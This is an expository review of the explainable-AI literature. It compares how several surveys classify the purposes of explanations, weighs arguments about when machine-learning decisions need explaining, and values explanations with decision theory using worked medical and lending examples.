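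Nunes and Jannach had the same difficulty with their own list and divided it into levels. They kept transparency, effectiveness, efficiency and persuasion as purposes of an explanation. They reclassified trust as a quality that users perceive in a system, and education as a goal of its stakeholders. They also separated transparency from *perceived* transparency, since users may believe that an explanation describes how a system works when it doesn't.

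The goals that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list include interactivity, the ability of users to adjust a model and interact with it. Interactivity describes how a system behaves towards its user, and it is a means to the user's own purposes. For example, a doctor might change an input and see how the prediction changes in order to find an error or decide how far to rely on the prediction.

Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, keep the two things apart by classifying explanations according to their properties and then asking which properties an application needs. Although the paper appeared online in 2026, its newest reference is from 2018, so it probably dates from around then and says little about recent research. They did not count papers. Their scheme has three dimensions:

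- **Source:** whether the explanation comes from the process that made the decision or is post-hoc.
- **Depth:** whether it covers only how the model used its inputs, or also how training produced the model.
- **Scope:** whether it justifies particular decisions or teaches someone about the model more generally.

Sheh and Monteath argue that different purposes call for different combinations. If a service robot surprises its owner, a plausible explanation that fits its behaviour may be enough, even if the robot actually decided in some other way. An investigator working out why a self-driving car made a mistake needs the true reason. The depth of an explanation matters when someone has to repair the system. If an image classifier mistakes a turtle for a weapon, highlighting the pixels it relied on may help someone spot the problem. Finding out what in the training led to the mistake may also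 show where else the classifier will go wrong.

This is a direct argument that the best explanation depends on its purpose. It seems right about investigations, but less clearly so about the robot. An owner who accepts a plausible but false explanation may wrongly predict the robot's next action, and Sheh and Monteath themselves warn that such explanations are unreliable outside situations people have observed.

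### Separating what people know from what they need

Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang (2021), in *Cases for Explainable Software Systems*, start from the situation in which someone becomes confused. They extended earlier classifications and did not count papers. Their four categories depend on who needs the explanation and whether it concerns the system in general or a particular case:

| | The system in general | A particular case |
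|---|---|---|
| End user | Training: learning how to use the system | Interaction: making sense of surprising behaviour |
| Expert | Validation: checking the model | Debugging: tracing and fixing an error |

"Training" here means teaching a person, not fitting a model. Most of the paper is about interaction in smart homes. In one example, Bob switches on the dishwasher at 7 pm, but it doesn't start because he once set a rule to save electricity at peak times. In another, the blinds stay down because Alice is watching a film. Sadeghi and colleagues think the need for an explanation grows with the complexity and cost of an action, and shrinks as people get used to it. Bob would presumably need the explanation about peak times only once or twice.

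Their scheme assigns debugging and validation to experts. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to this kind of assignment, which they found in many earlier frameworks. Some of those frameworks sort people by expertise, for instance into novices and experts, and others by role, for instance into model builders and model users. Both kinds infer what people need from their group.

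Suresh and colleagues see two problems with this. The first is that people in the same group can need different explanations. A doctor and her patient both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, but the doctor knows far more about medicine. The second is that people in different groups can share a need, such as debugging. Suppose a bank's records show a missed payment that never happened. The developers see nothing odd in the data, but the applicant knows the record is wrong. If 300 applicants report the same error, they have found a fault in the system without knowing anything about machine learning.

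They therefore describe a person's knowledge separately from her needs. Knowledge can be formal (as in textbooks), instrumental (as in knowing how to use a tool), or personal (which includes experience and values). Each kind can concern machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider social setting, so there are nine combinations. The applicant who remembers making the payment has personal knowledge of the field. Someone who has studied how banks used to deny loans to whole neighbourhoods has formal knowledge of the social setting.

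This scheme can help researchers choose participants for experiments. If they can't recruit enough doctors, medical students may be acceptable substitutes, unlike random members of the public, because they share some of the doctors' formal knowledge.

Needs have three levels. At the top are two long-term **goals**, understanding the model and trusting it. Below these are seven **objectives**:

1. debug or improve the model;
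2. ensure that it complies with standards or regulations;
3. work out how to act on its output;
4. justify actions that the output influenced;
5. understand how one's data is being used;
6. learn about a domain;
7. contest a decision.

As an example of learning about a domain, Suresh and colleagues cite someone who had a model that predicted surgeons' future performance. This person wanted to learn from the model what makes a surgeon good, and had no interest in the predictions themselves.

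The lowest level is **tasks**, things a person can do with an explanation right away. One task can serve several objectives, and the table gives the main examples.

| Task | Papers, out of 58 | Objectives it can serve |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a given prediction is reliable | 5 | Act on the output, contest a decision |
| Detect mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour | 8 | Contest a decision, ensure compliance, debug |
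| Find out what information the model uses | 6 | Justify actions, understand data use |
| Find out how different factors influence the output | 11 | Learn about a domain, ensure compliance |
| Learn the model's strengths and limitations | 5 | Act on the output, debug |

Methods such as counterfactual explanations are ways to carry out a task, so they are not on any of the levels. The suitable method depends on the objective and what the person knows. Suresh and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant from a neighbourhood that lenders have historically avoided. Telling her that she would have got the loan if she earned $3,000 more leaves it to her to change. If she wants to contest the refusal, evidence that the model discriminates would be much more useful.

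Suresh and colleagues coded 58 papers to see whether their scheme could describe existing research. They found the papers by searching keywords on sites such as Google Scholar and arXiv, following citations, and checking the bibliographies of earlier surveys. They left out papers that introduced a technique without discussing its users, or that mentioned users only in passing, such as by noting that interpretability matters to doctors. At least two of them coded each paper, and they discussed any differences until they agreed.

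Debugging or improving a model and justifying actions each appeared in 21 papers, and no other objective appeared in more. Debugging was this common partly because this review, unlike that of Nunes and Jannach, accepted papers about developers. Researchers wrote about broad aims more often than about specific tasks a person would do with an explanation. Trust appeared in 26 papers, while none of the five tasks appeared in more than 11.

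Every category in the scheme appeared in more than one paper. This is only weak evidence for the scheme, since Suresh and colleagues had developed the categories by reading the same literature, along with work on law, education and other subjects. The needs that did not fit are more informative. Some papers described explanations meant to persuade users or to get them to adopt a system. Suresh and colleagues left persuasion out because their list covers what people want for themselves, and persuasion is a need that someone else, such as a company, imposes on the user. That is reasonable for a list of needs, but an account of why companies provide explanations would need to include persuasion.

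### The lists side by side

The next table shows how many works each review lists under each category. The counts are comparable only within a column, because the reviews covered different papers. Nunes and Jannach's column gives ranks for their two most common purposes, and Sadeghi and colleagues did not count papers. Some of the matches between categories are approximate.

| What someone wants | Nunes and Jannach | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Langer and colleagues | Sadeghi and colleagues | Suresh and colleagues |
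|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the model | Transparency (1st) | Informativeness (111) | Transparency (29) | Training | Understanding (16) |
| Trust it | Trust | Trustworthiness (9) | Trust (78) | – | Trust (26) |
| Find faults or improve it | Debugging | Transferability (50), accessibility (31) | Debugability (29) | Debugging, validation | Debug or improve (21) |
| Decide well with its help | Effectiveness (2nd) | Part of informativeness | Effectiveness (19) | Interaction | Act on the output (13) |
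| Check it against laws or norms | – | Fairness (14) | Legal compliance (35), fairness (34) | – | Compliance (17) |
| Justify a decision to others | – | – | – | – | Justify actions (21) |
| Learn about the world | Education | Causality (7) | Science (17) | – | Learn about a domain (10) |
| Contest a decision | Scrutability, in part | – | – | – | Contest (7) |
| Know how one's data is used | – | Privacy awareness (1) | Privacy (4) | – | Data use (6) |
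| Persuade people or win acceptance | Persuasiveness | – | Acceptance (29) | Part of interaction | Left out |

All five lists include understanding a model and either finding its faults or improving it. The lists differ most on justifying a decision to others, which ties for first place among Suresh and colleagues' objectives but has no clear counterpart on the other four lists. Most categories on those four lists involve one person trying to make sense of a system. But a doctor who follows a model's advice may also have to defend it to a patient or colleague, with reasons that make sense to someone who has never seen the model.

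Several of the labels cover more than one purpose. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define informativeness much as Lipton does, as information that helps a person relate the model's answer to her own decision. But most of the papers they list under that label are attempts to find out what goes on inside a model. A long set of rules extracted from a neural network may satisfy an engineer with that aim but be useless to a doctor with a patient waiting. The total of 111 is therefore a very poor measure of how many researchers were trying to help people make decisions.

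"Confidence" also has two meanings. For Barredo Arrieta and colleagues it concerns whether a model is robust and stable, while for Langer and colleagues it is how confident people feel when they use a system, which they can feel even if the model is unstable. "Education" means learning from a system in Nunes and Jannach's review and learning how to use one in Langer and colleagues'. For "trust", Nunes and Jannach define the purpose as increasing users' confidence, whereas Langer and colleagues want people to trust a system only as much as is warranted, so an explanation that increases confidence in a poor model meets only the first definition.

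Suresh and colleagues' objective of acting on the output has a similar problem. It covers both a doctor deciding how much weight to give a prediction and a loan applicant seeking recourse, meaning changes she could make to get a better decision next time. The doctor needs to know how often the model is wrong about patients like hers, but an error rate won't tell the applicant what to change. None of the five lists has a separate category for recourse.

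The reviews are also less independent than they look in five separate columns. Five of the nine goals in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' list are essentially Lipton's motives. Langer and colleagues took their five groups of people from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. The 58 papers that Suresh and colleagues coded include Lipton's essay and the paper by Tomsett and colleagues that proposed six roles. When a motive appears on several lists, some of the agreement is there because later lists reused earlier ones.

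Another of the 58 is a survey, *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* by Adadi and Berrada (2018), which analysed 381 papers. Suresh and colleagues coded it under improving a model, complying with regulations, justifying results, gaining knowledge and finding unknown flaws. They count it once in their totals, the same as a study of a single program. Coding can also go wrong in simpler ways, as when Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' table does not list Lipton's essay under causality, although causality is one of his five motives.

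These counts can only show what researchers write about, and the most recent dates from 2021, before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use. Contesting a decision appears in just seven of the 58 papers. Suresh and colleagues report that the papers on contesting decisions and on data use mostly cite law to argue that people have these needs, and seldom develop methods to meet them. The low count may mean that few people want to contest decisions, or that people who build explanation methods rarely meet anyone turned down by a model.

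## Arguments about when explanation is needed and when it is not

Counting papers shows which reasons researchers give for wanting explanations, but not whether those reasons are good. Some writers have instead tried to work out by argument when a decision needs explaining. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that the need comes from "incompleteness", which means that the formal problem statement developers use to train and test a model leaves out something people want. Lipton had already pointed out this mismatch between test scores and real aims. Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe the kinds of gap and the cases in which nobody needs an explanation.

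### A gap is different from a margin of error

Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of uncertainty is an estimate of a missile's location that combines several sources. Suppose one radar has a typical error of 30 metres and another a typical error of 40 metres. If the errors are independent and average zero, the best combination of the two readings has a typical error of 1/√(1/30² + 1/40²) = 24 metres. The operators don't know exactly where the missile is, but they know how large their error is likely to be. If both radars plot positions on the same map, and that map is 200 metres out, the calculation still gives 24 metres because it doesn't include the map's error.

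Developers can calculate the likely size of errors caused by a small dataset or a poor sensor, but nobody has measured the bias caused by incompleteness. Suppose a self-driving car completes 3,000 test drives without a crash. Its crash rate on such drives is probably below 1 in 1,000, since a car with that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 without a crash. More crash-free drives would lower this bound. But if every drive took place in dry weather, the bound doesn't apply to snow, however many more dry drives the car completes.

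Once somebody thinks of snow, the engineers can test for it, and the gap becomes an ordinary uncertainty. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe something similar in research on fairness and privacy, where formal definitions led to much rigorous work that didn't depend on interpretability. Incompleteness therefore depends on what people have specified so far, and a need for explanation can disappear when they specify more.

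### Five kinds of gap

The first of Doshi-Velez and Kim's five scenarios is scientific understanding. Nobody has a complete formal statement of what knowledge is, so a scientist can't train a model to maximize it. She has to ask for explanations that she can turn into knowledge. *Trust in AI* replies that scientists can build rival hypotheses into different models and see which model fits new data best, without looking inside any of them. That works well once somebody has a hypothesis. But Caruana and colleagues first saw a jump in pneumonia risk at age 67 in a graph of their model, and then had to find hypotheses to explain it.

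In the safety scenario, engineers can't list every situation in which a system might fail. Even 30 yes-or-no facts about a road, such as whether it is wet and whether a cyclist is present, can combine in more than a billion ways. Testing each combination for one second would take 34 years. Engineers may also fail to flag some bad outputs.

The ethics scenario concerns ideas such as fairness, which may be too abstract to encode completely. Developers can protect the groups they think of and still miss a bias they didn't consider. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Developers built gender bias into them unintentionally, and people noticed it only afterwards.

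Sometimes a model is trained to optimize a substitute for the real goal. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this mismatched objectives, and give the example of a clinical system optimized for cholesterol control that doesn't account for whether patients will adhere to the treatment. Suppose drug A lowers cholesterol by 40% but half the patients stop taking it, while drug B lowers it by 30% and 90% of patients continue. The average reductions are 20% and 27%, so B is better, but the system recommends A. A faithful explanation would list the patient's cholesterol readings and the strength of the drug. A doctor might notice that adherence is missing, but only if she thinks of it herself.

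The last scenario is a trade-off between objectives, such as privacy and prediction quality. Each objective may be fully specified, but people may not know exactly how one affects the other and may have to decide case by case. This is the weakest case for explanation. A hospital that wants to know how much accuracy it loses by protecting its patients' privacy can train several models with different levels of protection and compare them. Explanations of individual predictions won't provide that comparison or determine how much privacy is worth.

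Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations "one of" the ways to make the effects of these gaps visible. The cholesterol and privacy examples show why the claim has to be this modest.

### Postal codes, advertisements and aircraft

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a decision doesn't need explaining if bad results have no significant consequences, or if the problem is so well studied and validated in real use that people trust the system despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, all of which work without human intervention.

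Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) dispute all three examples in their university textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. They argue that society wants people to have some insight into how advertisers profile them. The developers of a postal sorter may need explanations to debug it or find security risks. An aviation company has to be in control of any situation that might arise, and explanations can help with that. They also object that the list leaves out who would receive the explanation, because whether a system needs explaining depends on who wants to know.

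Mucsányi and colleagues accept the reasoning behind the exemptions and add that almost any explanation will interest somebody. Suppose a postal sorter handles a million letters a day and misreads 0.5% of the codes, so 5,000 letters go astray. The people waiting for them have no use for an explanation of the model. A developer who learns that half of those letters came from one town does want to know why. But she can start by grouping the errors by camera, handwriting and type of envelope, and if they all passed under one dirty camera, she has found the cause without having to explain the model. Mucsányi and colleagues' point shows that explanations are useful in more cases than the examples suggest, but it doesn't show that people need them.

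Collision avoidance is a harder case because a failure can kill hundreds of people. Only the system's record can exempt it from needing an explanation, and that record covers only the conditions in which people have used the system. If many small drones start flying near airports, the engineers can't assume that years of success with airliners will carry over. The exemption should therefore lapse when conditions change. A good test score isn't enough for an exemption either. The neural networks in the pneumonia project had the best scores, but no hospital had used them to decide whom to admit.

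The exemption for low-stakes decisions depends on whether one considers the stakes of each decision or of all of them together. Showing somebody the wrong advertisement does little harm, but if an ad server shows well-paid jobs mainly to men, millions of these small decisions can together do serious harm.

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, grade explanations as not helpful, beneficial or critical. The grade depends partly on how a person and a machine share control. If an operator steers a robot remotely, the robot has nothing to explain. They also see no need for explanation when the machine has full control, particularly when the reason for its decision is obvious. Explanations become critical when the machine supports a person's own task, as when a tutoring program gives a student hints or a doctor has to make the final decision about a patient.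 They are beneficial when the system already works at its best without them but someone would still gain from them. For example, doctors may be happy to rely on a diagnostic black box with an excellent record, while researchers want to learn about the disease from it.

These grades help in designing a system that people and a machine operate together. They help less after something goes wrong, since an investigator will want to know why a fully autonomous car crashed. Rosenfeld and Richardson also call an explanation critical if users would reject the system without it. By that standard, an explanation could be critical for a poor model that should be replaced instead.

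### What makes two tasks alike

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest four factors that may give different tasks the same explanation needs:

- **Global or local.** A scientist studying how galaxies form needs the general pattern, while a refused applicant needs the reasons for one decision.
- **The gap and its severity.** Somebody may be merely curious about how self-driving cars decide, may want to check that a car is safe in cities without having a full list of tests, or may have a specific list, such as the sensor readings that would send the car off the road by 10 centimetres. The gap may also lie in the inputs, the costs or the training procedure.
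- **Time.** A decision at a patient's bedside leaves little time for reading, but a scientist or somebody investigating discrimination may have hours.
- **Expertise.** A clinician can treat autism and ADHD as members of one group, developmental disorders, and so take in more at once. She may even prefer a larger model that confirms facts she knows, while a hospital ethicist may care only about whether the decisions are ethical.

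Doshi-Velez and Kim present these ideas as hypotheses. If the hypotheses are right, the purpose of an explanation matters largely through the four factors, and a designer can't decide what to build from a list of purposes alone. Preventing a medical error at the bedside and spotting abusive posts on social media are very different purposes, but both involve a quick decision about a single case, so Doshi-Velez and Kim expect the two tasks to have some similar explanation needs. A doctor who wants to check a prediction may need one explanation during an emergency and another at a review the following week, although her purpose is the same.

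Methods may also differ in ways that their names don't reflect. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks". A chunk might be a raw input, a whole typical case, or a concept such as "neurological disorder" that stands for several diseases. Explanations differ in how many chunks they contain, whether they arrange the chunks in a hierarchy, and how they combine them. People may find some mathematical relationships between chunks more natural than others.

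To find out which methods suit which tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose three levels of evaluation.

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The people who do the job | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations |
| Human-grounded | Usually members of the public | A simplified task | People predict what the model will output |
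| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A computer calculates a proxy measure | A program counts the inputs that a model uses |

An application-grounded test measures the result that matters, such as how many errors doctors find. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how well explanations written by people help others do the same task. Such tests take a lot of experts' time.

Human-grounded tests are cheaper. In one version, people see two explanations and choose the better one. In another, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For the loan formula, they would look at an applicant's income, missed payments and debt ratio and say whether the bank would approve the loan. In a third, they say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. These tasks test how well people understand the model rather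 than borrowers, so somebody could do them perfectly and still not know when to overrule the model.

Functionally-grounded tests need no participants, but they depend on evidence from other studies. For example, counting inputs is a reasonable way to compare explanations only if experiments with people have shown that fewer inputs help. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that a study should match its claim, so anyone who claims that an explanation helps doctors should test it with doctors or on a closely related task.

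Doshi-Velez and Kim also imagine a table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in each cell. Researchers could then use statistics to search the table for hidden factors that make tasks or methods alike, and to predict which method would suit a new task. Filling the table would be expensive, since ten tasks and ten methods, with 30 participants per cell, would take 3,000 sessions. They therefore suggest testing their hypotheses first on cheaper, simulated tasks.

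### Four philosophical objections

Some philosophers doubt that people need explanations even when the stakes are high. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) sets out four arguments for this view and replies to each.

Robbins (2019) argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on the method that produced it. People have to explain hitting somebody but not craving Chinese food. Likewise, few people minded that nobody could readily explain the moves of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because a bad move does no harm. This point is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's low-stakes exemption, and Buijsman finds it uncontroversial.

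Robbins then raises a "Catch-22" about high-stakes decisions. An explanation is useful only if somebody can tell which considerations are acceptable. But if people already know that, Robbins says, they can write those considerations into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning.

Buijsman replies that people can often judge a decision without being able to write down the rules for making it. They can tell whether somebody has identified a cat correctly and for sensible reasons, but they can't define "cat" precisely enough for a program. Most people can also recognise good driving without being able to specify it in full. The pneumonia project supports this reply. Doctors saw at once that asthma was a bad reason to lower a patient's estimated risk, but they would have needed to know far more to list all the good reasons a program should use to predict who will die.

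Robbins is still right that showing a pattern won't settle whether to use a model if nobody can tell whether the pattern is acceptable. And where people can write down the acceptable considerations, as with a simple rule about who qualifies for a benefit, they should.

London, also writing in 2019, argues that hospitals should judge both treatments and models by whether they work, preferably as shown by randomised trials. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They have also harmed patients by relying on plausible theories that turned out to be false.

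Buijsman objects that a diagnostic model is more like a doctor than a drug. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it, for example because it helped similar patients in a trial, and other doctors can assess that reason. But Buijsman admits that this argument isn't conclusive, since patients may value their doctor's record of good decisions more than her ability to give reasons.

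London's standard is also stricter than it first appears. A high score on old hospital records is no substitute for a randomised trial. Nobody ran one on the pneumonia project's neural networks, so London's argument gives no support to using them. Even a trial could miss the problem. Suppose a hospital assigns 4,000 pneumonia patients at random, half to usual care and half to a model that decides whom to admit:

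| Patients in each group | Deaths under usual care | Deaths when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with asthma | 5 | 20 |
| 1,900 others | 190 | 171 |
| All 2,000 | 195 | 191 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is possible. The totals show no sign of harm, although the model has quadrupled the deaths among asthma patients. The hospital would discover this if it looked at asthma patients separately, but it can't check every possible group, so somebody has to suspect asthma first. Reading the model's rules is one way to form that suspicion.

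Durán and Jongsma defend a version of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer cannot give reasons for it. They also claim that post-hoc explanations lead to an infinite regress. If a second program explains a black box, users must know that the second program is right, which seems to require a third.

Buijsman answers that explanation tools usually aren't black boxes, so the problem is whether their results are faithful. Counterfactual explanations easily avoid the regress. If a loan applicant learns from a tool that a debt ratio of 0.35 would have been enough, the bank can check this without a third program by entering 0.35 and seeing whether the model approves the loan.

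Buijsman thinks feature attributions are safe too, because they correctly represent part of the model's behaviour, but a correct attribution may still mislead somebody who doesn't know what it measures. Mucsányi and colleagues report that different explanation methods can give significantly different results for the same input. The loan applicant's income likewise counted for or against her depending on the baseline.

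Krishnan's 2020 argument is the broadest. She reviews the goals that explanations are supposed to serve and argues that people can often achieve those goals by other means. To fight discrimination, for instance, they can compare outcomes, inspect the training data and test the model on artificial cases. Buijsman largely agrees, but adds that these checks may not catch everything in practice and that explanations may still help.

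Krishnan also suggests that, when combining a model's output with other evidence, we find out whether the model and the human expert rely on the same indicators. Suppose a doctor and a model each answer a yes-or-no question about a scan correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of scans and both are wrong on 1%, so when they agree, they are right about 99% of the time (81 out of 82). If they rely on the same indicators and always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds no information, and they are right 90% of the time. As Krishnan would expect, a hospital can tell these situations apart by comparing the doctor's errors with the model's.

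Disagreements are harder to resolve. If their errors are independent, the doctor and the model disagree on 18% of scans, and each is right in half of those cases, so their overall accuracy doesn't show which one to trust. Buijsman points out that when two people disagree, we ask for their reasons. If the model relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the scan, the doctor has grounds to ignore the model's answer. More detailed error rates might sometimes help too, but they are least likely to exist for unusual scans.

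Developers can use outlier detection to warn that a case is unlike the training data, but Buijsman observes that the warning doesn't show whether the model has handled the case sensibly or absurdly. An explanation might show this to a reader who knows enough about the subject.

Buijsman's replies show that the objections fail as general arguments, but he does not claim to have proved that any particular use of a model requires an explanation. He considers it partly an empirical question whether people spot mistakes better when they understand the reasons for an output. Krishnan herself accepts that scientific discovery and public acceptance may call for interpretable models.

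### Reasons that only people can give

Some requests for an explanation are requests for a justification. Rosenfeld and Richardson define a justification as an account of why a decision is correct, which need not be connected to how the model reached it. Suppose the loan applicant also has a large overdraft, which isn't an input to the formula. The bank could defend the refusal by citing the overdraft, which might be a good reason not to lend to her. But the overdraft didn't affect her score, which will stay at −0.2 if she pays it off.

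A faithful explanation can also fail to justify a decision, since it doesn't show whether the penalty for the applicant's missed payment is reasonable. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that explanation methods can't supply this justification. A model gives an input a large weight because doing so produced accurate results in training. Anyone defending that weight has to defend the decisions people made when they trained the model.

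One such decision is how to balance types of error. McDermid and colleagues describe a self-driving car that may mistake a life-size picture of a person on the side of a bus for a pedestrian. Developers may accept more of these false alarms so that the car misses fewer real pedestrians. If a passenger asks why the car braked, a heatmap can highlight the picture. Explaining why anyone would sell a car that makes this mistake requires describing the developers' choice and their reasons for it.

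The bank would have to answer the applicant's question about the missed payment in the same way. It could tell her which past loans it used, how it weighed the cost of a default against the cost of refusing a good customer, and who set the cutoff at 0. She may want to know this even though the formula is completely transparent. And a bank that uses a black box can still fully explain why it chose the training data and what checks it ran.

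Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four types of explanation by what people want to change. At the bank, they might look like this:

| Yao's type | What it provides | A request at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | The model's inner mechanisms | A developer asks which step of the calculation produced a strange score |
| Explication | An output in terms people can understand | The applicant asks what the −0.2 means |
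| Expectation | Stable generalisations about the model | The loan officer asks how it usually treats people with missed payments |
| Role | A justification for using the model in its social setting | A regulator asks why the bank lets the model decide, and who can overrule it |

Yao uses the term explanatory pluralism for the view that no type of explanation can be reduced to another and that each has its own standard of success. An explanation can also be accurate without producing understanding, and people can gain understanding from one that is only approximately true, such as Newton's physics, which schools teach before relativity.

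Pluralism makes Doshi-Velez and Kim's exemptions more precise, because an exemption from one type of explanation doesn't extend to the others. A pilot may not need to know which calculation produced a collision warning, but the public can still ask why the authorities approved the system. If all four types are called "explanations", a company can answer a request for one by supplying another. If the applicant complains that the penalty for a missed payment is unfair and the bank sends her a feature attribution, the bank has given her accurate information but hasn't addressed her complaint.

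### From a gap to an explanation

An incomplete problem doesn't automatically need an explanation, because more testing might help more. To favour explanation, the argument needs six further premises:

1. The missing requirement matters enough in this use to be worth investigating.
2. Nobody can yet turn it into a measurement or an adequate set of tests.
3. A violation would show up in the kind of explanation available.
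4. The explanation is faithful on that point.
5. Somebody who sees the violation would recognise it and could do something about it.
6. The same time and money spent on testing would achieve less.

The asthma rule satisfies the first five premises quite well. Lives were at stake, nobody had a test for misleading effects of past treatment, and doctors could see the rule in a transparent model, recognise the problem and correct it. The premises fail for the bank's regulator, who can simply compare approval rates. They also fail for the cholesterol system, because to see that it neglects adherence, someone would have to notice that adherence is missing.

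*Trust in AI*, which holds that people can judge a black box by running it at will, mainly disputes the second premise. It argues that if an aim such as fairness is vague, people should define it before they build the model. This is good advice, but it assumes that they can express the aim as something a computer can calculate and can obtain suitable data. Doshi-Velez and Kim are concerned with cases where these assumptions fail. *Trust in AI* acknowledges that interpretability can then help, because inspecting a model may require little or no new data and can reveal a problem before anyone has defined it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often people can specify what they want before they start using a model.

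*Trust in AI* also argues that an explanation can be enough to reject a model, but that approving one still requires tests. Suppose an explanation shows that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by looking for spoons. One can infer that it will do badly on pictures of sauce without spoons, even before collecting any. But dozens of reassuring discoveries about what the model has learned would not establish that it performs well.

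Mucsányi and colleagues put more faith in explanation. They describe researchers who create a difficult new set of test images, add similar images to the training data, and then look for another difficult set. They doubt this will ever produce a model that works everywhere, and prefer to find out which cues the model uses and then train it to use better ones. Their criticism of endless testing is fair, but developers still need to test whether the new cues work. In the chocolate sauce example, developers can use the explanation to decide which pictures to collect, then use those pictures to check whether the repair succeeded.

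The sixth premise compares the value of two kinds of information, which can be done formally with decision theory. A medical example from McDermid and colleagues shows why this comparison matters. They trained two neural networks on 1,839 intensive care admissions to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. On 231 other admissions, the networks were 86.5% and 87.1% accurate, with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.93, so there was little reason to choose between them on these scores. DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method, showed large differences between them. Age, gender and ethnicity had almost no importance in the first network, while age and gender had more in the second. The first also relied more on things a clinician would normally consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode.

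McDermid and colleagues conclude that performance alone is not enough to judge such a model. For age and gender, testing looks like a strong alternative to explanation, since regulators already know to check these characteristics and can compare error rates between groups. McDermid and colleagues also warn that a model that ignores age and gender isn't necessarily less biased. The case for explanation is stronger for the breathing data, because a regulator who saw only two similar scores would have had little reason to ask about those data. Agreement with clinical knowledge is a reason to prefer the first network, but a trial would be needed to show that patients do better with it.

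## The value of an explanation for a decision, worked out formally

Comparing an explanation with more testing requires putting a value on both. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025, revised 2026) does this with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. It defines an explanation's value as how much it improves a particular decision, so a short or intuitive explanation has no value unless it helps somebody decide better. In a blog post about the paper, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman of Northwestern University complains that many researchers propose explanation methods without saying which task the methods should improve.

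### A biopsy decision

A decision problem has four parts:

- **State:** the fact that matters and that the decision-maker doesn't yet know, such as whether a patient has a disease.
- **Action:** what she can choose, such as a biopsy or no biopsy.
- **Utility:** a score for each combination of action and state.
- **Signal:** everything she sees before choosing, which may include the patient's file, a model's prediction and an explanation.

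One also has to know how often each signal occurs together with each state. In this invented example, the four groups of patients are equally large:

| Group | Irregular edge on the scan | Family history | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 0.1 |
| 4 | No | No | 0.1 |

A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if she doesn't. No biopsy scores 0.5 in either case. A missed disease and a healthy patient spared a biopsy can have the same score because only the difference between the actions affects the choice. A biopsy scores 0.5 more than no biopsy if the patient has the disease and 0.5 less if she doesn't, so it is worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 50%.

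The **baseline** is the best average score for someone who knows how common the disease is but nothing about the individual patient. Overall, 40% of patients have it. Doing a biopsy on everyone scores 0.4 and doing a biopsy on no one scores 0.5, so the baseline is 0.5.

The **benchmark** is the best average score possible with a given signal. A doctor who knows each patient's group and its risk does a biopsy on group 1, where her expected score is 0.9, and scores 0.5 on each of the other three groups. Her average is 0.6, so full information is worth 0.1.

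Now suppose a doctor sees only an explanation, which mentions only the edge. Patients with an irregular edge have an average risk of 70%, so she biopsies them and not the others. Her average is (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6. The explanation is worth the full 0.1, although she can't tell group 1 from group 2.

An explanation that mentions only family history is worth nothing, even if it is perfectly faithful. The average risk is 50% for patients with a family history and 30% for those without, so she still can't do better than skipping every biopsy.

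These values depend on how harmful a biopsy is. If skipping the biopsy scores 0.8, finding a disease is only 0.2 better than not looking and a needless biopsy is 0.8 worse, so the chance of disease has to be above 80% to justify a biopsy. The table also includes another explanation, which reveals only whether the patient has both signs.

| Score for no biopsy | Baseline | Value of full information | Edge only | Family history only | Both signs or not |
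|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |

The explanation about the edge is the best of the three when a biopsy is fairly safe. It is useless when a biopsy is risky, because an average risk of 70% no longer justifies one, and the doctor then needs to know which patients have both signs. The best explanation can therefore change even though the model, the patients and the doctor's job stay the same, so "helping a doctor decide" is too vague a purpose to determine which explanation she should get.

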